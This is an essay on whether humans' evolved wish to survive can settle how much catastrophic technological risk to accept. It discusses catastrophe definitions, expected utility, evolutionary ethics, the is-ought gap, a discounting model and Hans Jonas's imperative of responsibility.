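# Whether the Value of Survival Can Decide How Much Catastrophic Risk from Technology to Accept

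## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

A catastrophic risk is a chance that very many people will die or civilization will collapse, with human extinction as the extreme case. An ordinary risk is a chance of harms that come one or a few at a time, such as road deaths. Some technologies, such as synthetic biology, geo-engineering and advanced artificial intelligence, carry catastrophic risks along with large benefits. Moral philosophers, economists and decision theorists (who study rational choice) disagree about how much benefit a society should give up to make a catastrophe less likely.

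It is roughly true that people want to live, that evolution shaped them to want it, and that most of them want humanity to go on after them. One could conclude that a society ought to put survival first whenever a technology threatens it, but whether that follows is much less clear, and so is what putting survival first would require in practice.

People at least talk about catastrophes differently from other losses. *Catastrophic Risk* (Stefánsson 2020) begins with a fire on a mountain train at Kaprun, Austria, that killed 155 people. The country went into mourning, and the regional governor spoke of a catastrophe. Stefánsson compares this with the 552 people who died on Austrian roads in 2010. Few would call that toll a catastrophe, and it even gave some cause for celebration, because the number had been falling steadily.

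The comparison wrongly dates the fire to 2010, the year of its road death figure. The fire happened on 11 November 2000, according to DW's *Chronology of the Kaprun Tragedy*. Road accidents killed 976 people in Austria that year, according to SYDOS's *Number of persons killed in road traffic accidents*, and NRSO's *Basic road fatalities figures, European Union 2001* confirms the figure of 552 for 2010. Correcting the date makes the contrast greater, because more than six people died on the roads in 2000 for every one who died at Kaprun.

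This could be a plain inconsistency, or it could reflect something real about losing many people at once. Stefánsson asks whether 155 deaths in one accident are worse than 155 deaths in a hundred accidents across four months, and whether a society should do more to prevent the single accident when the expected number of deaths is the same. We cannot obviously answer either question by appealing to the wish to survive, however strong, since everyone who died wanted to live in both cases.

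### Three questions inside "survival matters"

The phrase "survival matters" can mean that people care about survival, which is a factual claim. It can mean that they have reason to care, which is a normative claim, or one about what people ought to do or have reason to do. It can also be a claim about weight, meaning how much ordinary benefit people should give up for survival.

A parent cares about a child's survival and, on almost any moral view, has reason to. The same parent drives the child to swimming lessons, at some tiny risk of a fatal crash, and few people would call that wrong. So agreeing that people care about survival, and have reason to, doesn't settle how much weight it should get against other goods. A government needs to know that weight when it decides whether to permit a technology. Many positions lie between two extremes. At one extreme, survival has absolute priority,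 which philosophers call "lexical priority", and no amount of any other good can outweigh it. At the other, a one in a million chance of a million deaths counts for exactly as much as one certain death.

No conclusion about what ought to be follows from factual premises alone. Philosophers call this the is-ought gap, and it is usually traced to David Hume. Anyone who argues from the fact that people wish to live to a duty to protect life therefore needs a bridging premise, which is a normative claim such as "people ought to get what they most want". The argument can be no stronger than that premise.

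### Whose survival

The question must also specify whose survival is meant. It may be that of an individual, a family line, the species or civilization, and a choice that protects one of these can endanger another.

*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) takes up an example that the economist Thomas Schelling gave in 1968. A family of four must fly and can choose among four aircraft. One is defective, and nobody knows which. Suppose the defective one is certain to crash and kill everyone aboard. Each person then has a three in four chance of living, however the family divides itself up. If they take four separate planes, exactly one of them dies and the family line is certain to continue. If they fly together, there is a one in four chance that they all die and a three in four chance that they all live and nobody has to grieve.

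Schelling thought society should encourage such a family to fly together, to spare its members bereavement. Someone who cared above all about the family line would have them fly separately. Concern for individual survival doesn't favor either choice, because each person's chances of surviving are the same in both cases.

The survival of the species also needs defining. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, starts with the extinction of the human species as the catastrophe to avoid, and revises this to the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". The extinction must be premature because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down. It would not be a loss in itself if distant descendants evolved so far that biologists would class them as a new species. Greaves argues that, from an impartial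 point of view, even the replacement of humans by other beings, such as genetically enhanced "posthumans" or artificial intelligence, need not be a catastrophe, provided that they had the intelligence and sentience that made humans special. Humans who left an uninhabitable Earth and flourished on other planets would also have survived.

That repair is sensible for an impartial observer, but it is far from anything a person's drive to survive is plausibly about. Someone who wants their grandchildren to live would take little comfort in learning that equally sentient machines will have the planet instead. An argument that starts from what people want and ends with the survival of intelligent life in general is no longer about what those people want.

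Civilization can also end while humanity survives. Greaves describes a nuclear war or pandemic after which a much smaller population lives at subsistence level and never rebuilds an advanced civilization. In another case, a totalitarian regime takes permanent control of the whole world, and most future people live badly under it. In a third, extreme climate change permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support without making extinction more likely. Someone who cared only about whether humans exist would not object to any of these outcomes, which suggests that hardly anyone cares only about human survival.

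### Expected value and expected utility

Most arguments about weight use expected value to combine how bad an outcome is with how likely it is. The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Suppose a farmer can take £40,000 for certain, or toss a fair coin and receive £100,000 on heads and nothing on tails. In pounds, the toss has an expected value of 0.5 × 100,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 50,000, which is more than 40,000.

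But suppose also that £40,000 would clear the debt on the farm, and that any money beyond it would merely be pleasant to have. On a scale from 0 to 100, the farmer might rate nothing at 0, £40,000 at 70 and £100,000 at 100. Such ratings are utilities: they measure how desirable an agent finds each outcome. The toss now has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, against 70 for the certain money. According to expected utility theory, a rational agent chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted utility, so the farmer should refuse the toss. In general, for an option A whose possible outcomes o₁ to oₙ have probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

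EU(A) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ).

The theory therefore allows for caution only through the utilities, because the probabilities simply multiply them. Stefánsson points out that cutting the chance of a disaster from 51% to 50% is then worth exactly as much as cutting it from 1% to zero, because each cut removes one hundredth of the disaster's disutility. It also follows that however terrible an outcome is, as long as its utility is finite, there is some probability low enough to make it worth risking for a slight gain. Stefánsson's example is risking human extinction for a 0.1% rise in global GDP. Some people find this implication hard to accept, and much of the dispute about catastrophic risk is over whether to accept it.

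### What makes a risk catastrophic

The word "catastrophe" has no agreed definition, and the choice of one affects the verdict on Kaprun. Stefánsson compares three.

The philosopher Martin Peterson calls an outcome catastrophic for an agent if its utility for that agent is at or below some threshold n. A society could set n so that the train fire falls below it but no single road accident does. Whether 155 road deaths together are a catastrophe depends on whether they count as one outcome. If a government raises the speed limit and 155 more people die over the next four months, it seems natural to treat the deaths as a single result of that decision, and they may well be a catastrophe. If the deaths have no common source, they look like many separate small outcomes. This is awkward, because a policy that treated catastrophes differently from other outcomes would then depend on a choice about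 how to count outcomes.

The threshold also has no role in expected utility theory. A terrible outcome already has a very low utility, and falling below n adds nothing to how much it counts. Peterson proved that aversion to catastrophe in this sense violates even weaker principles than those of expected utility theory, so anyone who defends it must reject more than that theory.

Ralph Keeney, whose 1980 work on public risk shaped how economists treat the topic, instead defined catastrophic risks by concentration. If two risks have the same expected number of deaths, the more catastrophic one is the one with a lower probability of killing more people. Formally, if (p, k) is a probability p of k deaths, then (p, k) is more catastrophic than (p′, k′) when pk = p′k′ and k > k′. Suppose that exactly one person dies on the roads every day, and that each day also brings a 1 in 155 chance of a train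 accident that kills 155. Both risks have an expected toll of one death a day, but the train risk is more catastrophic. The definition does not directly rank the Kaprun fire against the road deaths of 2000, because those are outcomes that have already happened, with different totals.

The concentration of deaths can matter for reasons that the number of deaths doesn't capture. Stefánsson imagines a remote village that has two doctors and would struggle to attract new ones. A 50% chance that both doctors die has the same expected number of deaths as the certainty that exactly one dies, but only the gamble can leave the village with no doctor. Stefánsson concludes that "deaths" in Keeney's definition must stand for losses in a broad sense, perhaps as broad as the total loss of welfare.

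Rheinberger and Treich extend Keeney's idea to risks with several possible death tolls. They illustrate it with the practice of keeping the US president and vice president on separate planes. Suppose each flight has a 1% chance of crashing. If the two travel together, they face a shared risk, which strikes everyone or no one, and there is a 1% chance that both die. If they travel apart, they face independent risks, which strike each person separately, and there is a 1.98% chance that exactly one dies and a 0.01% chance that both do. The expected number of deaths is 0.02 either way.

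Catastrophe aversion is a preference for the less concentrated of two risks with equal expected deaths. Catastrophe acceptance is the opposite preference, and catastrophe neutrality is indifference between the two. Most of the surveys that Rheinberger and Treich collected suggest that people are generally not catastrophe averse.

A more serious limit of Keeney's definition is that it needs exact probabilities. Stefánsson notes that nobody has these for artificial intelligence or geo-engineering, so the definition cannot classify some of the risks that people most often call catastrophic.

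The third definition comes from Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, for whom a catastrophe does harm "so great and sudden as to seem discontinuous with the flow of events" before it. This fits ordinary speech about Kaprun well, since the fire interrupted normal life while the road deaths were part of it. Stefánsson adds that if catastrophes really are discontinuous with other losses, it might be rational to handle them with some rule other than expected utility. But Posner's definition requires the harm to be sudden and to seem discontinuous. A decline that took two centuries to destroy civilization would not be sudden, and it might never seem discontinuous to anyone living through it.

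Stefánsson does not choose among the three. Keeney's is the most useful for comparing risks because it isolates the effect of concentration by holding expected deaths fixed. A loose sense of the word "catastrophe" on its own, meaning very many deaths or the end of civilization, is good enough.

### Four risks with the same expected deaths

In 2007, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a test case in which a government faces three environmental problems, each with an expected toll of 200 deaths. The government can eliminate each problem at a specified cost. The first will kill 200 people for certain. The second has a 50% chance of killing 400 people and otherwise will kill nobody. The third has a one in a million chance of killing 200 million people and otherwise will kill nobody.

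Sunstein's series stops short of extinction, so this report adds a fourth case, with a one in 40 million chance that everyone alive, about 8 billion people, dies. The expected toll is again 200 deaths.

| Risk | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain deaths | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| Even-odds risk | 1 in 2 | 400 | 200 |
| Mass-death risk | 1 in 1 million | 200 million | 200 |
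| Extinction risk | 1 in 40 million | about 8 billion | 200 |

If only expected deaths count, the four risks tie, and a government that can afford to remove only one could choose at random. Sunstein would give priority to the mass-death risk over the two smaller ones, on the grounds that losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the US population at the time, would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200. This reasoning is consistent with expected utility theory. If losing 200 million people is twice as bad as a million separate losses of 200, then a one in a million chance of it is as bad as 400 certain deaths, so expected utility theory ranks that risk first. Other reasons for ranking the four unequally require a different decision rule or a different idea of what is at stake.

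The probability of one in 40 million is stipulated to keep the expected toll at 200. Nobody knows the real probability of extinction anywhere near that precisely, because the events that could cause it have either been very improbable historically or have no precedent (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025, *Extinction of the human species*).

The extinction risk differs from the mass-death risk in more than size, because extinction would leave nobody to mourn, rebuild or have children. After 200 million deaths, roughly 39 out of every 40 people would still be alive and could do all three. The 200 in the last column includes only the deaths of people now living, not the people who would never be born.

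## The view that the drive to survive gives reasons, and the gap between is and ought

Someone who ranks the extinction risk above the other three could argue that people evolved to cling to life and protect their children, so they should obviously do more to prevent the death of everyone than to prevent the same expected number of road deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* distinguishes descriptive evolutionary ethics, which explains how people came to have their moral attitudes, from prescriptive evolutionary ethics, which uses evolution to support conclusions about what people ought to do. This argument is prescriptive, and several writers have developed it in detail.

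### The case for deriving norms from evolved drives

In *Justification Through Biological Faith*, the philosopher and historian of science Robert Richards (1986) gave one of the most careful versions of this view. He asks the reader to grant one empirical claim, that selection among kin and among groups shaped human beings to care about their community's welfare, to help people in distress at some cost to themselves, and to approve of others who do the same. Creatures with that history reason by rules of logic, such as modus ponens (from "if A, then B" and "A", conclude "B"). Richards thinks they also reason by moral rules, such as the rule that lets them conclude "I ought to do it" from "this action enhances the community good". On his account, someone who sees a child drowning and concludes "I ought to try to save this child" has followed a rule correctly and committed no fallacy.

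If somebody disputes the moral rule, Richards appeals to a more general rule that allows us to infer "y ought to act in x-fashion" from "y is fundamentally x". In his view, evolution made human beings fundamentally altruistic, so they ought to act altruistically. He would defend the general rule as philosophers defend rules of logic, by showing that it preserves what people already find valid in their experience.

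The political scientist Larry Arnhart (2008) begins with desire instead. In *Moving from "Is" to "Ought"*, he agrees with Thomas Aquinas that a thing is good insofar as it is desirable. He counts at least twenty natural desires that appear in every society because they have a basis in human biology, and he judges social practices by how well they satisfy those desires. His best argument is that people can ask why whenever a philosopher tells them they ought to do something, and he thinks the only final answer is that doing it will fulfil them or make them happy. This argument has some force, because a duty with no connection to anything anyone could want would be hard to take seriously.

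In *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Clément Vidal takes evolutionary ethics to conclude that survival is the highest value, and then asks what should survive and for how long. He answers that the process of evolution itself should survive forever. On the is-ought gap, he thinks people will reason from nature to morality whatever philosophers tell them, so they should learn to do it well. He compares two arguments. In 1851 Herbert Spencer argued that because nature weeds out the weak, society should not protect the poor. Other people argue that because humans need biodiversity, we should promote it. Both arguments go from a fact to an "ought", and Vidal asks why anyone would accept one and reject the other.

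I think this question has a fairly simple answer, which is that the two arguments leave out different premises.

The biodiversity argument depends on the premise that people ought to have what they need, which hardly anyone rejects. Hardly anyone accepts the premise Spencer's argument requires, that society ought to copy natural selection. In both arguments, the "ought" in the conclusion comes from the normative premise, and the facts about nature only show how to apply it.

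A more modest version comes from a debate on LessWrong, an internet forum, about which values an artificial intelligence should learn. RogerDearnaley's *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* proposes the values that human beings evolved to have, without claiming that anyone ought to have them. As practical advice to fellow humans, Dearnaley says that killing everyone clearly violates evolved moral intuitions, so people who share those intuitions should avoid whatever would lead to it.

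### Where the argument needs help

As an argument about catastrophic risk, the evolutionary case could run as follows:

1. Natural selection gave nearly all human beings a strong drive to survive.
2. A catastrophe would defeat that drive for very many people at once.
3. People ought to protect whatever their evolved drives aim at.
4. So people ought to prevent catastrophes.
5. This duty outweighs any ordinary benefit.
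6. So a society ought to give up ordinary benefits whenever a technology threatens a catastrophe.

Steps 1 and 2 are factual. Step 4 does not follow from them without step 3, the bridging premise. Step 6 does not follow without step 5, another normative premise, which is about weight. Richards, Arnhart and Vidal all argue for something like step 3, but none of them argues for step 5.

Step 3 is false as it stands, because some evolved drives are drives to do terrible things. The philosopher Alan Gewirth objected to Richards that natural selection also produced murderous impulses. Richards replied that different selection pressures produced those, and that only the altruistic motives are moral. But both kinds of motive evolved, so the reason to follow only the altruistic ones must be something other than their having evolved. An anonymous reader of Arnhart's post similarly objected that people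 also want to commit violence, cheat on their partners and make war, and that anyone who leaves these desires off the list is using a standard from outside it.

Richards's way of sorting the motives is also awkward for anyone who wants to defend survival, because it gives moral authority to concern for the community and none to the will to survive. Another critic, William Hughes, had raised the case of a wife whose husband treats her as a slave, and Richards considers what to say if she leaves. In his view, she acts morally if she leaves to protect the rights of a member of the community, who happens to be herself, but neither morally nor immorally if she leaves only to preserve herself.

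### Hume on inference and Moore on meaning

Step 3 faces two famous objections that people often conflate. *G.E. Moore's Open Question Argument Against The Naturalistic Fallacy* (2022) lists both among its definitions of the "naturalistic fallacy", but they are separate, and answering one may not answer the other.

In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume remarks that writers on morality start with claims about what is the case and then move, without saying so, to claims about what ought to be. Hume says that "ought" expresses a new relation, so these writers owe their readers an explanation of how it could follow from claims of such a different kind. Suppose that a bridge will collapse if forty lorries cross it, and that forty lorries are about to cross. It follows that the bridge will collapse, but not that somebody ought to stop the lorries, unless one adds that people ought to prevent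 such collapses. That premise is so obvious here that nobody would bother to state it, which is also why such premises are easy to overlook in arguments where they are less obvious.

Some defenders of evolutionary ethics say Hume supports their view. Arnhart (1998), in *The New Darwinian Naturalism in Political Theory*, reads Hume's passage on "is" and "ought" as an attack on philosophers who tried to derive morality from reason alone. On this reading, Hume thought that moral judgments describe how normal people would feel about an action in standard conditions, much as "the tomato is red" describes how the tomato would look to people with normal sight in ordinary light. Arnhart traces the strict separation of facts from values to Immanuel Kant instead. Curry (2006), in *Who's Afraid of the Naturalistic Fallacy?*, also defends a Humean ethics based on evolved desires and argues that no version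 of the naturalistic fallacy rules it out.

They may well be right about Hume, but the logical point holds regardless of who made it first. Arnhart nearly concedes this in the 2008 post, where he says the move from facts to values is psychological, not logical, because normal people predictably react to certain facts with approval or disapproval. This is a plausible account of how people reach moral conclusions, but it doesn't help someone judge whether a conclusion is correct, since Spencer's admirers presumably felt approval too.

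Richards's rules look like a better answer to Hume because a rule of inference is not a premise, but a rule can still be bad. Modus ponens is a good rule because it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Richards's moral rule would do so if an action could ever enhance the community good and still be wrong, and many people think framing an innocent man to prevent a riot would be such an action.

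Richards cites an experiment on scientists with no formal training in logic. When the experimenters presented the rules schematically, 11% of them failed to recognize modus ponens as valid, and almost 60% failed to recognize modus tollens (from "if A, then B" and "not B", conclude "not A"). He uses the result to show that people can have an evolved tendency to follow a rule and still need education to recognize it. But the result also counts against him, because modus tollens would be valid even if every scientist had failed to recognize it. Its validity therefore does not come from any human tendency to accept it. If moral rules resemble logical ones, their authority does not come from having evolved either.

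G. E. Moore's argument in *Principia Ethica* (1903) is about the meaning of the word "good". If "good" meant "helpful to the survival of the species", then the question "this helps the species to survive, but is it good?" would be as silly as "he is a bachelor, but is he unmarried?" But a competent speaker can ask the first question without confusion. Moore thought the same was true of any definition of this sort, and concluded that "good" does not name a natural property. Ruse (2017) counts evolutionary progress among the definitions that Moore's argument covers. *The Naturalistic Fallacy and Theological Ethics* (2018) points out that the argument applies just as directly to attempts to ground morality in God.

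Many philosophers now think Moore's conclusion goes too far. Sturgeon (2006), in *Ethical naturalism*, replies that two terms can name the same property without having the same meaning. For example, water is H₂O, but before this was discovered people could sensibly have asked whether it was. Goodness might likewise turn out to be a natural property, which we would learn through investigation rather than from a definition.

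If goodness turned out to be whatever promotes survival, Moore would be wrong. But anyone who argued from "this promotes survival" to "this is good" would still need that identity as a premise, so they would be meeting Hume's demand for a link, not refuting it. The identity would also need evidence, and a drive to survive is poor evidence for it, since people have strong drives toward many things that are not good. Conversely, someone who accepts everything Moore said can still hold that survival is good and argue validly from there. Hume's point matters more for catastrophic risk because it shows where the argument from evolution needs a further premise.

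### Four ways to supply the missing premise

We can test each repair on someone who does not care whether humanity survives. One such person might be a rich, childless man of ninety who is dying and could pay to develop a technology that would probably cure him but has a small chance of killing everyone. He very much wants to live and does not care what happens to other people.

Dearnaley repairs the argument by making its conclusion conditional: "if you want humanity to survive, don't do what would destroy it." This requires almost no assumption beyond the principle that people should take the necessary means to their ends. It is good advice for the many people who want humanity to survive, but it gives the old man no reason to hold back. The parallel advice, "if you want to survive, do what gives you the best chance", even supports his going ahead.

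The conditional also does little to show how much weight survival should get, even for people who care about it. The parent who drives to swimming lessons wants the child to live but also wants other things. To get from "you want humanity to survive" to "you should give up this technology", one has to know how much the person wants survival compared with what the technology offers.

In *Natural Goodness* (2001), the British philosopher Philippa Foot held instead that people evaluate living things by the way of life of their kind. An oak with shallow roots is defective, and so is a wolf that eats with the pack but takes no part in the hunt. Human beings depend on one another's care and good faith, so a person without them is defective too. Foot judged traits by the part they play in the life of the species, not by their evolutionary function. Casebeer's *Natural Ethical Facts* gives a more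 openly evolutionary account, on which a life goes well or badly depending on how well it satisfies the functional demands of our evolved nature.

On Foot's view, the old man is a bad specimen of humanity. He may ask why he should mind that. Foot would answer that good practical reasoning is part of what makes a good human being, so his failure to see a reason is itself a defect. She can therefore judge him without appealing to his wishes, which the conditional did not allow, but philosophers still dispute whether her judgment gives him a reason.

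But nothing about the human way of life determines how much a community should spend to remove a one in a million chance of disaster. A good oak has leaves as well as roots deep enough to hold it up. Likewise, a community that spent everything on avoiding danger would be as defective, by this standard, as one that ignored it.

Constructivism, as Sharon Street defends it, holds that there are no reasons independent of what people value. Someone has a reason to do something when it follows from that person's own values, together with the facts. Street is best known for arguing that evolution poses a problem for belief in independent moral truths, and Street (2006) ends by sketching how a view of this kind avoids the problem. Evolution explains why people value survival, and valuing it gives them a reason to pursue it. The bridging premise is then a general theory of reasons that applies to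 every value, evolved or not.

A constructivist can say more to the old man than Dearnaley can, though perhaps not much more. If he has endowed a library and wants it to last, he has a reason to want readers, even if he hasn't noticed it. But if nothing he values depends on humanity's future, he has no such reason. Street has accepted conclusions of this sort in later work, even for an imagined Caligula who coherently values torturing people. The weight of a reason also depends on each person's values, so two people who both want humanity to continue could have reason to accept quite different levels of risk.

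The last repair appeals to the fact that nearly everyone thinks the death of everyone would be terrible. Their agreement is only another fact, so the repair also needs a premise about what should be done, such as "a government should act on what nearly all its citizens want". That is a respectable premise for public policy, and it deals with the old man, at least in practice, because it only has to justify stopping him, not show that he has a reason to care.

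The difficulty, as Dearnaley acknowledges, is that people agree about so little. Evolved intuitions provide only a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of outcomes and leaves others unranked. They put survival above extinction, but they do not settle, for example, whether to accept a one in 40 million chance of extinction in return for a cure for malaria. In a reply to a critic, Dearnaley adds that this definition of "human values" covers only the part on which people generally agree.

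Even so, Dearnaley recommends making survival a hard constraint and flourishing a soft one. That is close to absolute priority, which a partial ordering cannot support. The supporting reason, that extinction is permanent, may be a good one, but it is a different argument that does not depend on evolution. Another commenter doubted that evolved values would even favor humanity as a whole, since they are at least as likely to favor "my tribe".

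So each repair can supply step 3 for some people, but none supplies step 5. A duty that binds the old man regardless of what anyone wants needs a different kind of premise, such as Hans Jonas's claim that humanity must exist because there could be no responsibility without it.

### What natural selection favors

Step 1 is also doubtful. To support the survival of humanity, the argument needs people to have a drive to preserve humanity as a whole. Evolutionary theory gives little reason to expect such a drive, though natural selection did give people a strong drive to stay alive and a strong attachment to their children.

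If the birds on an island will exhaust their food supply unless they lay fewer eggs, a bird that lays more than its neighbors still leaves more descendants, at least for a while, and they inherit the habit. Restraint therefore dies out, even if every bird would have done better if all had shown it. The American biologist George Williams used reasoning of this kind in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966) to argue that biologists should rarely explain a trait by its benefit to the group, let alone to the species. Selection mostly favors genes that leave more copies in the next generation than rival genes do.

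Some biologists think that Williams's generation went too far in rejecting group selection. Arnhart cites work according to which groups of altruists can spread when selection between groups is stronger than selection within them, and Richards's theory relies on something similar. But selection between groups favors traits that help one group against another. Richards suggests that small acts of charity within a clan would have helped it "against competing tribes". Humanity as a whole has had no population of rival humanities. Other human species have died out, but a handful of cases is far too few for selection to have produced a drive to preserve the species.

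Selection can even destroy a population, which biologists call evolutionary suicide. W. D. Hamilton worked through one example in 1967. A male normally passes his Y chromosome only to his sons, who are half of his offspring. Suppose a mutant Y disables all sperm that do not carry it, and its carriers father as many offspring as other males. All their offspring are sons who inherit the mutant, so it reaches twice as many offspring as an ordinary Y and spreads. Females become scarcer each generation until none are left, and the population dies out. Genes on other chromosomes may evolve to suppress the mutant in time, but nothing guarantees that they will.

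All of this is compatible with people caring about humanity. Arnhart, following Hume and Darwin, describes how sympathy that began within the family can extend to the whole species, though it almost always remains weaker toward strangers. That seems about right. On this account, concern for humanity is an extension of narrower drives that depends a good deal on culture and reflection, and the narrower drives can conflict with it. The dying man's survival instinct is working properly, and it leads him to put everyone else at risk.

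### "The Paradox of Doom"

An economic model makes the difference between individual and collective survival more exact. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, ask how the risk of death affects people's patience. In each period there is a probability M that humanity goes extinct and, if it does not, a probability m that any given person dies. Both probabilities are constant over time, and m does not rise with age. The model leaves out every other reason for impatience.

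The result in each case is a discount factor, the weight a decision-maker gives to consumption one period ahead compared with the same consumption now. For a purely selfish person, the discount factor is (1 − M)(1 − m), the probability of being alive to enjoy that consumption. If such a person dies, it makes no difference to them whether everyone else dies too.

The head of a family who values the consumption of all its members equally has a different discount factor, (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b), where b is the birth rate. The family grows by a factor of (1 + b)(1 − m) in each period that humanity survives. When births exactly replace deaths, this growth factor equals 1 and the discount factor is 1 − M. The family head then discounts only for the risk of extinction, which having children cannot offset.

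Growiec and Prettner also take the perspective of a "selfish gene", the biologist Richard Dawkins's image for selection at the level of genes. A child carries about half a parent's genome, so one birth does not fully make up for one death. They represent this loss with an exponent α between 0 and 1. With a constant population, the discount factor becomes (1 − M)(1 − m)^(1 − α).

Suppose m is 2% a year, α is one half, and the population is constant. The table shows how much weight each perspective gives to consumption 50 years ahead at two levels of extinction risk.

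| Perspective | Yearly discount factor | Weight at M = 0.1% | Weight at M = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish individual | (1 − M)(1 − m) | 35% | 22% |
| Genetic lineage | (1 − M)(1 − m)^½ | 57% | 37% |
| Family | 1 − M | 95% | 61% |

Higher extinction risk cuts the weight of the future by the same proportion in every row, because every row contains the factor 1 − M. This produces the paradox in the paper's title. People who come to believe extinction is more likely should become less patient, and impatient people invest less in anything whose benefits come later, including preventing extinction. Growiec and Prettner suggest that this helps explain why societies spend so little on preventing catastrophes.

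Growiec and Prettner allow one exception, for measures that people believe will actually lower the risk. This exception is large, since hardly anyone would pay for prevention they expected to fail. Growiec and Prettner infer the effect on prevention from the discount factor and do not model the choice to pay for it. A simple calculation with their formula for the family shows why this matters. If the family enjoys the same utility u every year, its expected total is u/M. At a risk of 1% a year, that is 100 years' worth of utility, and permanently halving the risk would add another 100. At 0.1%, halving it would add 1,000. The gain shrinks as the risk grows, which fits the paradox, but a gain worth 100 years of present utility is still an enormous incentive. The model therefore explains neglect of the distant future in general better than it explains neglect of prevention.

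People seem to be more impatient than either risk would justify. Growiec and Prettner cite a meta-analysis of experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33% a year on average, though estimates vary widely. Economists usually put the rate for whole economies at about 5%. A benefit 50 years away keeps about 9% of its weight at a 5% rate, but less than a millionth at 33%.

The model shows what concern for one's own life, family or genes would imply, though it does not measure anyone's drives. In all three rows of the table, extinction matters only because it ends that life, family or lineage, so the deaths of billions of unrelated people add nothing. Other evolutionary models predict special caution about risks that strike everyone together, but there too the caution serves the genes that produce it. Growiec and Prettner do include a social planner who adds up the welfare of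 the whole population, but they assume the planner's concern for everyone and do not derive it from the selfish gene.

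## The view that humanity must exist because all other values depend on it

The dying man of ninety has no children and no concern for strangers, so neither his drives nor his values give him a reason to leave the dangerous cure alone. The philosopher Hans Jonas (1903–1993) thought the man would still have a duty to do so. In Jonas's view, humanity ought to go on existing whether or not anyone alive wants it to, because responsibility would disappear with the last beings who can take it.

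Jonas studied under Martin Heidegger, left Germany because of the Nazis, and later taught in New York. He sketched his view in a 1972 lecture and developed it in a 1979 German book, published in English in 1984 as *The Imperative of Responsibility*. The environmental movement adopted the book but, according to *Hans Jonas' Ethik der Verantwortung* (Theis 2019), read it selectively. Jonas himself attributed the book's success to a general feeling that humanity might be gambling with its own existence, rather than to its philosophical foundations. Those foundations matter here because they are supposed to explain why the old man has a duty.

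### From metabolism to a duty that there be people

*Technology and Responsibility* (Jonas, 1972) argues that people can have duties about the existence of humanity because modern technology has made it depend on what they do. The paper quotes a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* about people who plough an earth that is "deathless" and "unwearied", a description that was roughly accurate for most of history. The harm people did stayed near them, so ethics dealt with neighbors and took the existence of humanity for granted. Maxims such as "love thy neighbor as thyself" assume that everyone involved is alive at the same time. The effects of modern technology, however, spread across the planet, add up over generations and often cannot be undone.

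Hans Jonas could not find a duty to ensure humanity's survival in older theories. Under Immanuel Kant's test, a person may act on a principle only if they could will, without contradiction, that everyone act on it. Jonas points out that there is no contradiction in the idea of humanity ending, or of people now securing their happiness in a way that prevents later people from existing.

Tiarsmith (2013), in *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, finds a similar gap in more recent theories, such as John Rawls's account of justice between generations. If people have duties to future generations only on the assumption that there will be some, a generation wrongs its successors by leaving them a depleted world, but wrongs nobody by depleting the world so badly that it has no successors. This suggests that something is missing. In 1972 Jonas could say only that its basis "can only be metaphysical", and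 toward the end of the lecture he admitted, "here is where I get stuck".

Jonas tries to get further by starting from biology. A bacterium has to keep taking in and expelling matter to stay alive, and he takes this to show that continuing to exist is one of the organism's own purposes. He distinguishes this from the purpose of a clock, which belongs to whoever made it. A court of law is a better comparison, because its judges themselves act for the sake of justice. Jonas also argues from evolution. Human beings plainly act for purposes, and they developed gradually from simpler things, so he infers that something like purpose must already have been present in those things, even where there was no mind to be aware of it.

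Jonas next claims that the capacity to have purposes is good in itself. He considers this intuitively certain, but he also argues that doubting it leads to a paradox, because someone who thinks it would be better to be free of all purposes, as in the doctrine of nirvana, has made that freedom a purpose.

If something is good in itself, Jonas continues, then it ought to exist, because that is part of what "good in itself" means. A particular person or society acquires a duty to the thing once it comes under their power. Jonas thought, for example, that people have a duty to stop killing off the great whales. As Tiarsmith explains the view, they have no such duty to every species that is losing out to its competitors, because humans are not the threat. Humanity comes first among the things people have power over, since human beings can choose their own purposes and take responsibility for other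 creatures, and nothing else we know of can do that.

Jonas's most famous example is a newborn baby, whose "mere breathing", he argues, obliges the people around it to take care of it. He offers this as one clear case in which an "is" contains an "ought". Chernilo (2017), in the chapter *Responsibility*, considers this the most radical part of Jonas's philosophy, because it bases a moral command on nature rather than on a principle. Parents do not usually deduce that they should look after their child. For Jonas, their care is the model for all responsibility, including responsibility for people who will live long after us.

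Jonas concludes that people must act only in ways whose effects are compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". He addresses this imperative to governments more than to private individuals, who can rarely affect the whole future. He allows that an individual may sometimes have a right to commit suicide, but says that humanity never does. The duty would therefore hold even against a unanimous vote, and the old man could not escape it by persuading everyone else alive to accept the gamble.

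### Whether nature can command anything

Jonas knew that he was arguing from "is" to "ought", and his answer to Hume was that the gap between them appears only to people who have already decided that nature contains no value. The natural sciences describe nature that way, but he denied that this is the only possible description. If value is part of what exists, he thought, a full account of what exists will include it, so there is no gap between "is" and "ought".

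This may be right, but it still relies on the bridging premise, which is now part of the account of nature. The claim that purposes are good is already normative, and anyone who doubts it will doubt the account. Much therefore depends on whether purposes are good in themselves.

The argument about nirvana doesn't show that having purposes is good in itself. Someone who takes a sleeping pill has the purpose of having no purposes until morning. That isn't paradoxical, and it doesn't imply that being awake and full of plans is good in itself. Jonas seems to have recognised the difficulty. He concedes in an endnote that the argument is partly *ad hominem*, since it exploits a "spontaneous preference" for one of two logically possible options. *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) suggests that Jonas knowingly used a technique of public persuasion because he thought the situation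 was urgent. Even on this charitable reading, the old man can say that he doesn't share the preference.

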